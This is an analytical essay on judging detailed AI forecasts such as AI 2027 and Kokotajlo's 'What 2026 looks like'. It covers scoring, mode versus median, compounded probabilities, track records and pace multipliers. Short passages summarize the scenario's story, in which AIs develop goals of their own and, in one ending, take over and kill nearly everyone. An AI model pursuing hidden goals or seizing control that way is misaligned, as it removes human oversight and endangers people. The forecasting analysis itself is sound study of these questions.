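# What counts as evidence for a detailed AI forecast: track records, backtests and the dispute over grounding

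## What a scenario forecast claims and what can be checked

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of the future that its authors offer, at least in part, as a prediction. The best-known one about artificial intelligence is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which runs from mid-2025 through the arrival of AI far more capable than people and its consequences. Most forecasters instead state the probability that a named event will happen by a named date. Policy institutes also write stories about the future, but they usually say these are not predictions. The think tank CFG, for example, calls its scenarios of advanced AI plausible and "not predictive". Because a scenario forecast is offered at least partly as a prediction, readers may fairly ask about its grounding, meaning the evidence and reasoning that connect its claims to something anyone can check.

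### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it one year at a time, starting with 2022 and taking each year's events as given when he drafted the next. He remarked that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. In his story, people enjoy chatbots but do not rely on them, and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train by 2023. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs in 2024, an AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. It stayed closer than he expected, though some of his predictions were plainly wrong. The story stops before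 2027, but he later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for that year.

He used the same method in AI 2027, which he published on 3 April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean through a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates computer programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. OpenBrain's AIs speed up AI research, and the better AIs that result speed it up further. Within about a year they surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. Signs then appear that the AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee chooses to continue and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

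*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and names five things that informed the story: extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI (Kokotajlo's former employer) and earlier forecasting successes, including the 2021 essay. These inform different parts of the story. The wargames were about 25 tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they start in April 2027 of the scenario, when the company has already automated coding. They can inform a guess about how governments react, but not about when coding is automated, because the players start after that point.

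### The claims inside one story

Some sentences in a scenario give a date and a number. In *AI 2027*'s account of 2026, the stock market rises 30%, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and 10,000 people join a protest against AI. Even specific claims like these need a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. "The stock market" could mean any of several indices, and one might rise 32% while another rises 25%. If the criterion names an index, anyone can settle the claim in January 2027. No authority publishes China's share of computing power, so the verdict on that claim would depend on whose estimate the judge accepts.

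A scenario's descriptions are harder to check than its numbers. AI 2027 describes a mid-2025 in which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) impress in selected demonstrations but bungle ordinary jobs and struggle to find a wide public, while specialised coding agents begin to change how programmers work. Two fair-minded readers could agree on every fact about 2025 and still differ on whether that passage came true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario's first year, puts the numbers in a spreadsheet, comments on the descriptions separately, and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In Collier's interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said that the predictions about new chip factories in his 2021 essay were not quantified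 enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

A scenario also makes causal claims. In AI 2027, China steals the model because coding automation is near, the theft narrows the American lead, and the narrow lead makes a pause riskier. An observer could date each of these events and still not know whether one caused the next. Conditional claims also go untested when their condition isn't met. If nobody automates coding in 2027, the claim that superintelligence follows within about a year will be neither confirmed nor refuted. The most alarming claims in AI 2027 depend on a series of such conditions. AI 2027 describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that point it splits into two endings that cannot both happen, so the whole document cannot come true.

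The date in the scenario's title is based on a milestone called the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines precisely. A company with such an AI system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. But nearly all the facts needed to check this are held inside a private company. A later milestone from the same group, the "automated coder", is also hard to check. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and no company is likely to face that choice publicly. Nobody can say the scenario's date was missed until 2027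 is over.

In August 2026, Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk, that the team had forecast computing power early and fed that forecast into the story. The published models of when coding automation arrives, and how fast AI improves afterwards, came later. They influenced the spacing of the milestones but mostly set out the team's reasoning, because moving the story from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. A flaw in those models therefore weakens the argument for 2027, but whether the models are flawed or sound does not show whether the team got the year from them.

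Last, the authors claim that the story as a whole is plausible. No event can settle that, because whether something happens doesn't establish whether it was plausible beforehand. Someone who wants to test the claim has to examine the reasoning or the people who did the reasoning.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Most of AI 2027's authors did not expect human-level AI in 2027, although newspapers took the scenario to mean that they did. The misreading comes from confusing two ways of summarizing an uncertain date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the modal year as the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median as the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived.

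A hypothetical forecaster gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives before 2027, 18% that it arrives in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the forecaster still thinks it 82% likely that the milestone will arrive in some other year. The cumulative probability reaches 28% by the end of 2027, 42% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029, so the median is in 2029.

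The real forecasts had that lopsided shape. Lifland and Jurkovic gave these medians for the superhuman coder in April 2025, alongside those of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall judgement (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch (three people) | none | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

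In the last column, each forecaster also allows for factors the models leave out, such as politics, and for the chance that the model is wrong. All the models had 2027 among their most likely years. Lifland defended the early peak in the discussion of *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong. He expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow around 2029, when companies can no longer multiply their spending and hiring. If the milestone has not been reached by then, he thinks it is less likely to be reached in each later year.

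Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. On the day of release, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that real events would move as fast or faster. In November 2025 the team added a note on mode and median to the scenario's front page.

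Mixing up the modal year and the median distorts any account of how the authors have changed their minds. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches experts across the board) was December 2030, which is three to four years later than the modal year of 2027 but only two to three years later than his earlier median. That spring, his median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

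Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can also leave a scenario with too few surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an author who thinks that some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. If the author always writes down the most likely outcome for each month, the story goes two years without a wild event, even though the chance of at least one in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks that AI 2027 probably contains too few such events.

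The same effect is stronger for durations. One of the steps between passing a benchmark and becoming a superhuman coder is learning to handle very large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this step a median of 3 months and an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months, on a lognormal curve, which has a long tail to the right. The curve peaks at about 0.4 months, but its average is about 8. An author who gave every step its single most likely length would write a story that moved much too fast, because a step can overrun by years but cannot be shorter than zero. The published models avoid this error by drawing a random length for each step, adding the lengths up, and repeating this many times. People who write a story by hand, one period after another, have only their own judgement to correct for it.

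### Multiplying probabilities

If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 70% each, it falls below one in a thousand. People nevertheless tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The 12% is the chance that all twenty claims are true. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of true claims is 18, and the chance that at least 16 are true is about 96%. A scenario that probably contains an error can therefore still be very likely to be mostly right.

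It is also wrong to assume that the claims in an AI scenario are independent, since many of them depend on a few common causes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the twenty claims is 98% likely, and a 20% chance that it is slow, in which case each is 58% likely. Each claim is still 90% likely on its own, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. The chance that all twenty hold is now about 53%, or 0.8 × 0.98²⁰ plus a negligible amount from the slow case. If the claims were always either all true or all false, it would be 90%.

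AI 2027 contains at least one strong link of this kind. Lifland argues that an early date for automated coding and fast progress from there to superintelligence go together, because both would follow if each unit of computing power and research adds a lot of capability. He and Jurkovic built a similar correlation into the gaps in their model. By this reasoning, a critic who multiplies separate guesses for "coding automated by 2027" and "superintelligence a year later" will get too low a probability for the two together.

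Correlation also means that the scenario tends to do either very well or rather badly overall. In the worked example, between 19 and 20 of the claims are true on average in a fast world, and fewer than 12 in a slow one. But not all the claims are closely linked. Rapid progress in coding, for example, is little help in predicting whether a committee votes to pause. For a chain of steps, the calculation can also be done without assuming independence. If each step has a 90% chance *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, the chance of completing twenty steps is 12%, whatever the correlations. Kokotajlo's method of taking each year as given and then writing the next lends itself to this calculation, but neither scenario gives the probabilities needed for it.

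### Trading likelihood for detail

Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully worked-out story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, that each layer of speculation lowers the probability, and that he had never been confident that every event in the 2021 essay would happen. On AXRP, Lifland described the aim as a story "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". On the large matters (the timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far the government steps in), the team tried to write what it thought most likely. For smaller details, it picked specifics that it knew to be improbable. For instance, the scenario gives its AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

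Kokotajlo's team accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, partly because writing one tests the team's own thinking. Kokotajlo says that writing out a possibility in full sometimes shows that something he had dismissed makes sense at every step, and sometimes exposes a plot hole he cannot fix. For example, Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which the company slows down for longer than a few months to make its AIs safe, but could not find geopolitical events that would allow this and still seemed realistic. Scenarios can also clarify disagreements, since people who disagree about "fast takeoff" in the abstract may find, when they compare two stories, that they disagree about something smaller or different. Kokotajlo sees scenario writing as a complement to ordinary forecasting, which he encourages everyone to do.

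This is a good answer to a critic who declares the forecast refuted because one detail is false, but a weaker one to somebody who asks what would count against the scenario. Kokotajlo's reply in 2021 was a challenge to produce an equally detailed rival story, written at the same time, that proved more accurate. The AI Futures Project later acted on a similar idea, offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for an error in the work, and bets on disputed forecasts. Comparison with rivals is a sensible test, but it only ranks stories against each other, and the best of them may still be a poor guide to the future.

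### Scores, and why most of the story escapes them

Forecasters who attach probabilities to their claims can be checked for calibration and accuracy. They are well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about nine in ten of the claims given 90% should come true. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A claim made at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it comes true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. Twenty such claims with 18 successes average 0.09, while answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

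Most sentences in AI 2027 come without a probability to put into the formula. A judge could treat every sentence as a claim of certainty, but that would penalize the authors for confidence they have disowned. Lifland, for example, would put the scenario's account of the AIs' goals at 20% at most. If that account turns out to be wrong, treating it as certain incurs a penalty of 1 point, while a 20% forecast incurs 0.04. If the judge instead lets the authors supply probabilities after the fact, they can choose ones that score well. The supplements do give probabilities for their dates, and these can be scored in time, but the superhuman coder will arrive once or not at all, and a single outcome provides almost no evidence about calibration.

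### Evidence that does not have to wait

The central events of AI 2027 lie in the future, so much of the argument over its grounding is about tests that people can run now. Many of these tests use the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. METR gives skilled people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started their model from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, and then modelled how fast the horizon would grow.

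In a backtest, the tester applies a forecasting method to past data, ideally data that played no part in building it, and compares the result with what happened. For example, the tester might use data up to 2023 to forecast 2025. A backcast is a looser check, in which the tester runs the model backwards from its start date to see whether it reproduces the known past. Lifland gives backcasts some weight, since he thinks it better for a model to fit the past, but he is uneasy about them. He believes that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially because he expects AI to beat people at tasks of any length, and past data provide little evidence for or against that belief.

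Both tests examine a method, while a track record is evidence about the forecaster. It consists of the scored results of predictions that the forecaster published before anyone knew the outcomes. Few people who write about advanced AI have a detailed track record covering several years. Kokotajlo has one because his 2021 essay is still online under its original date, with his later corrections marked as edits.

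## The authors' earlier predictions

In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, Spicer (2025) scored Kokotajlo's 2021 essay in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. The scoring covered the first three of the five years in the essay, which had passed by then.

Jonny Spicer, who worked at the forecasting organisation Sage, first had to turn a story into a list by going through each year and noting anything he could reasonably treat as a meaningful prediction, with or without a number. For example, he recorded "The hype is building" as "In 2022, the hype is building". He also listed the cost of training the largest models and a newsfeed algorithm that nudges people towards less hate speech.

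Spicer gave each item a correctness mark and a difficulty mark. Correctness runs from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) through 2 (expert consensus), 3 (speculative but on trend) and 4 (above trend or oddly detailed) to 5 (prescient with no trend to go on). He multiplied the two marks to get a "smartness" score of up to 10. The scoring took him about an hour, and he relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. He then showed the result to Lifland, who was working on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, and changed several correctness marks afterwards. Lifland did not review every item carefully and does not endorse all the scores.

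| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness, calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row differs from the one on Spicer's page, which gives column totals of 19, 8 and 6. These add up to 33, but the page gives a grand total of 35. A commenter noticed the column errors but wrongly concluded that the grand total should be 37. The two missing items may be predictions about 2022 that Spicer overlooked but o3-mini, an OpenAI model, found when he asked it to extract predictions from the same text. The numbers fit if he added these two to the 2022 row but not to the column totals. In that case, all seven of the 2022 predictions on his own list were right and the only ones not scored as right were among the model's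 additions, so the score depends partly on who selects the predictions.

Spicer's reported mean correctness of 1.43 doesn't match his rows either. That mean would take 50 points over 35 predictions, but the rows add up to 47, for a mean of 1.34. On either figure, Kokotajlo got more than half the items fully right and about a fifth wrong, and his accuracy fell each year.

### Hits and misses, 2022 to 2026

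Kokotajlo reviewed the whole essay with Collier during 2026, the last year it covers. His prediction of the order in which AI technologies would arrive holds up best. He had reasoned that once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it to generate text, which gives you a chatbot. After that, you let it write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, a technique now known as chain of thought. Then you connect several models, so that one calls another and a third reviews the work. Kokotajlo called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and they are much like today's agent frameworks. He also predicted that in 2025 companies would have lost interest in making models bigger and would be trying to make them run longer before answering.

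He also predicted that useful assistants would arrive in 2026, which he and Collier both count as a success. If anything, he underestimated how many people would use them. He wrote that hundreds of millions would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He forecast model sizes, which reach trillions of parameters by 2025, by extending trends in the work of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Collier accepted his estimate of training costs for 2023 and his claim that revenue would cover them within about a year, pointing out that the largest training runs had passed $100 million and that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023.

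*What 2026 looks like* was furthest off on propaganda. It predicted that Russia and American political campaigns would use language models to shift opinion on a large scale by 2024. By 2026 the internet would have split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and a "Christian Coalition" would have its own email, payments and social network. None of those separate systems appeared. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo says that technology companies in 2021 seemed willing to influence politics through their moderation decisions, and that he extended a trend that then stopped. He told Collier that he was probably just wrong. He also thinks it possible that covert propaganda is as large as he predicted and that nobody outside the bot farms can see it, but public evidence could not settle that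 claim.

The industry also built chip factories more slowly than he expected. He predicted that "lots of new fabs" would ease the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer found seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory.

Kokotajlo expected an AI to match expert Diplomacy players in 2025, but Cicero came close in 2022. He recalls that it was only that good when its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games, whereas they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. He predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their owners in 2026, an idea he now blames on not having done "napkin math" about the cost of processing video and the small revenue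 it would bring. The essay also refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won.

Several verdicts depend on whom you ask:

| Prediction for 2024 | A favourable verdict | An unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No substantially bigger models | Spicer: among the most impressive predictions | Collier: companies did train some bigger models |
| Chatbot hype begins to fade | A commenter on Spicer's post: "completely on the money" | Spicer: among the predictions that seemed most off |
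| The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Collier: he saw it coming, though he dated it two years late | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten: an error, since the controls came in late 2022 |

In the section on 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that the two countries are "now" in a full-on chip battle, and the dispute is over what "now" means. The battle began in 2022 and was still going on in 2024, so the prediction is correct if "now" means that the battle is under way in 2024, and wrong if it means that the battle begins that year.

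After skimming his own list, Spicer had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had been too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. The later misses over propaganda and separate internets fit that impression. It gives more support to the early part of AI 2027, which is mostly about what coding agents can do, than to the later part, which depends on espionage, a government's reaction and a committee vote.

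### The comparison with Asimov

Spicer took his scales from Arb, a research firm that in 2022 scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work to find out whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose writers famous for their stories because choosing people famous for correct predictions would have biased the results.

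Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. Its staff found the predictions by searching and reading, and contractors scored hundreds of them. Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Arb's data sheet lists the year of each claim, its target year, its difficulty and the reasons for the verdict, and the firm offered readers $5 for every cell they could show was wrong. One reader disputed the mark for Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a continental radar net with an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because of autopilots. It changed the mark to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was plainly wrong.

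On these scales, Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, and Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and 3.37. Spicer, who made the comparison, warned that it was somewhat unfair. Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, while Kokotajlo's predictions on Spicer's list were for about two years ahead on average, if each refers to the middle of its year. Even over that short range, Kokotajlo's yearly mean for correctness fell from 1.67 to 1.13.

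Asimov's successful predictions were also harder to make than Kokotajlo's. Dividing mean smartness by mean correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points, weighted by those points. For Asimov it is about 3, "speculative but on trend". For Kokotajlo it is 2.4 or 2.5, depending on which figure for mean correctness is right, so his successes were closer to "expert consensus" than his reputation suggests. Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

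Different people also did the grading. Spicer tried to reproduce Arb's marks for one of Asimov's newspaper articles with OpenAI's models, and seven of the ten predictions he could match got the same score. Human graders can disagree much more. Karnofsky rated the futurist Ray Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", while the blogger Dan Luu gave Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu concludes, against Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists have done quite badly overall. He threw out any statement hedged with "may" as unfalsifiable and judged the rest strictly. A figure like 1.43 would mean more if one grader had applied the same rules to Kokotajlo and to other people who wrote about AI in 2021, a comparison Spicer suggested.

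### Hindsight and what insiders knew

Everyone who has graded the essay already knew how things turned out. Alexander remarked that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the past four years. This is praise, as he intended, but readers who know the history can correct the garbled parts without noticing. For example, "bureaucracies" reads like a forecast of agent frameworks now that they exist. In 2021 the word would have covered many designs, including the Diplomacy-playing systems that led nowhere.

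Hindsight can also count against a forecaster, because an event tends to look inevitable once it has happened, and a grader may then mark its difficulty too low. Spicer marked both correctness and difficulty after the event, and the overall direction of the errors is unknown. A better procedure would be to have one person write resolution criteria from the essay without knowing the outcomes and another apply them. o3-mini did badly as a grader, which casts doubt on using a model whose training data stop early in place of the first person. Its correctness marks differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average, on a scale that goes up to 2, and it confidently resolved a prediction about 2030.

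The essay may also not have surprised people who followed the field. Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, found it remarkably prescient but thought AI 2027 rather ordinary, and wondered whether a well-informed reader in 2021 would have found the earlier essay ordinary too. Kokotajlo replied that it had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him at the time that it seemed about right. Spicer's difficulty marks support his account, but Kokotajlo is relying on memory, and people who like a post are more likely to write to its author.

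Thane also asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage came from unusual judgement or just from paying attention to the right things before others did and extrapolating in fairly basic ways. Kokotajlo answered that he knew no other way to make unusually good predictions. That seems right. In 2021, a person could beat most commentators on AI by taking scaling trends seriously. By 2025, though, a large audience was doing so, and a forecaster needed some further advantage to beat it.

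### Luck and selection

Readers of AI 2027 heard about the 2021 essay because it had done well. Suppose 50 people had written such essays, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Four years later, readers would hear mostly about the essays that had succeeded.

The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. It drops to 40% with ten writers, and to 39% with 50 writers who each have a 1% chance. Nobody knows how large the pool was. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop and hoped it would inspire others. Few people seem to have written long, dated stories about AI that year, so 50 is probably too many. But a great many people made bold claims about AI in other forms, and any of them might have become famous for their record instead.

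A successful record is still some evidence of skill, even after allowing for selection. Suppose five of the 50 writers are skilled and have a 40% chance of success, while the other 45 have a 5% chance. On average, two skilled writers and 2.25 of the others will succeed, so it isn't surprising that somebody does. But the author of a successful essay has a 47% chance of being skilled, compared with 10% for a writer picked at random.

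The reader needs a second result to move much beyond 47%. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that psychological traits help predict who will do well when there are few past results, and that past performance becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. Spicer's 35 items provide much less evidence than 35 independent results would, because they all come from one story and many depend on the same bet, that larger models would keep getting more useful. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Alexander wrote on behalf of the AI 2027 team that they had no illusions about being as lucky again.

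### Lifland's tournament record

Among AI 2027's authors, Lifland has the more conventional credentials. Alexander describes him as a superforecaster who ranks first on the forecasting initiative of RAND, an American policy research organisation. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers set the questions and the resolution criteria, many people give probabilities for the same events, and a formula scores them. Tournaments avoid most of the problems with Spicer's exercise, because no grader has to decide which sentences count as predictions or whether "the hype is building" came true.

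Reaching the top of any leaderboard takes luck as well as skill, so Lifland's true advantage is probably smaller than his rank suggests. Tournament questions also have to resolve soon enough to be scored, so his record is good evidence of his judgement over months or a few years, but weaker evidence that he can predict when an unprecedented technology will arrive.

His record doesn't clearly support the date in the scenario's title either. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than the story's date. Somebody who trusts the team because he is its best tournament forecaster should give weight to his estimate.

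### Grading *Situational Awareness*

A second long forecast from the same period illustrates how such grading works when the claims contain more numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that by 2027 AI might well be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Much of his argument rested on trends in raw computing power, algorithmic efficiency and improvements made after a model's main training. He expected each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three.

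An audit in June 2025, a year after the forecast, compared these trends with public data. Investment, chip production and electricity use were on course. Computing power for individual models was scattered around the trend, with xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an order of magnitude above it and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic a third to a half below. The largest training clusters had around 100,000 chips, compared with the 300,000 the trend implied. Revenue was several months behind. The audit could give only wide ranges for the two less tangible trends: 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 for later improvements. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 0.5 falls inside both ranges, but they are so wide that almost any plausible estimate would.

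In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude graded Aschenbrenner's predictions. The person who published the results wrote the prompts and the framing, Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The clearest miss Claude found was on revenue, where the best figure was $60 billion a year against a predicted $100 billion by mid-2026. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, months before the deadline, wasn't so bad, and the publisher softened the wording. Another complained that the review had neglected the arms race with China, which was central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and the publisher added a section on it. An AI can gather evidence for dozens of claims with little effort, but in this case a human reader had to point out that a central claim had received too little attention.

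Another scorecard, from mid-2026, also relied on Claude for much of the research and drafting. It rated three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it rated wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a durable lead. The scorecard's author admitted that this verdict depends on a broad reading of the prediction. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, he was right. Unlike the earlier gradings, this one includes a published list of the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later.

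None of these gradings could settle the main claim, about AI doing a researcher's work by 2027. The confirmed predictions are mostly about what goes into AI, such as money and chips.

### From ordinary progress to superintelligence

Collier told Kokotajlo that she found parts of AI 2027 implausible but that his 2021 essay had been "pretty right", and asked how far that should move her towards trusting him. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he said. He thought AI 2027 was easier in that it looked fewer years ahead, but harder in that it added large organisations of AIs working together, systems that keep learning while in use, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion. The 2021 essay covered the steps from predicting text to generating it, then to chain of thought and agents. He had similarly told Thane in 2025 that the first essay extended fairly ordinary growth in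 AI capabilities and its effects on society, whereas AI 2027 does so for about two years before "things go wild".

Collier appealed to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thinks people misuse it by calling claims extraordinary when they merely dislike them. He gave the example of economists who rule out growth above 10% a year as unprecedented, although today's growth rates would have looked unprecedented before the Industrial Revolution. He suggested instead asking how far-fetched the 2021 essay would have seemed to you in 2021, and comparing that with how far-fetched AI 2027 seems now. Collier pointed out that at almost any moment in history it was correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen.

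Kokotajlo also appealed to a wider record, saying that over the past decade the "sensible moderates" on AI had kept being wrong, while people such as Shane Legg had forecast well. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, was predicting in the 2000s that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo conceded that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and some others had expected human-level AI too early. This record is a reason to distrust confident dismissals of fast progress, but as evidence for an intelligence explosion it has the same weakness as the 2021 essay, because the moderates were wrong about ordinary progress.

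The best argument that the record does carry over comes from what Kokotajlo left out of the essay in 2021. In a later note he explained that his median date for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote it, and that the takeover in his unfinished draft followed from the trends underlying the published story. The same model therefore produced both the successful predictions and the alarming ones. But he also wrote in the note that he thought many readers who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had found the essay about right and missed where the story was heading. Whether or not they had missed it, people with very different expectations about superintelligence could accept the same account of 2022 to 2026, so its success is only weak evidence about which of them is right. If people who expect an intelligence explosion would have given the essay a 40% chance of doing this well, and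 people who don't would have given it 30%, a reader who started at even odds should now put the probability of an explosion at 57%.

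## Checking AI 2027 against events so far

Readers can compare AI 2027 itself with events, as well as judging its authors by Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published grades for the part of the scenario set in 2025. They mainly wanted to measure how fast real events were progressing relative to the scenario, because they planned to use the result to adjust their predicted dates.

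### The pace multiplier

In the method the AI Futures Project describes, forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction. If events are roughly following it, the forecasters estimate the speed of events and lengthen or shorten the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. They express the speed as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as the scenario.

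OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which gives a multiplier of 2/6, or 0.33. Lifland's own figure, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, is 0.44. Counting to the end of June and the end of October gives 3/7, or 0.43, so the difference may come only from which day of the month one counts to. Over such short periods, small choices like this change the result a lot.

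When the actual value hasn't yet reached the predicted one, the grader has to find the point in the scenario that matches the actual value. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the scenario's score rose in a straight line, it would have reached 74.5% about a fifth of the way through the predicted rise.

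### Results for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions. They averaged within categories and then across them, which put progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, and used 65% as the headline figure. Without the categories, the mean of all 15 was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the first method because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, while most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capability more directly. Their choice lowered the headline figure, so it is hard to argue that they made it to make their forecast look more accurate.

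| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | far behind |
| 80% time horizon | a curve leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | about on the curve | 1.04 (0.66 on the curve first published) |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | about 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | reached in October | 0.44 |
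| Computing power | several predictions | mostly on schedule | near 1 |
| Uplift in AI software research | rising through 2025 | about where the authors had thought it started | 0.17 |

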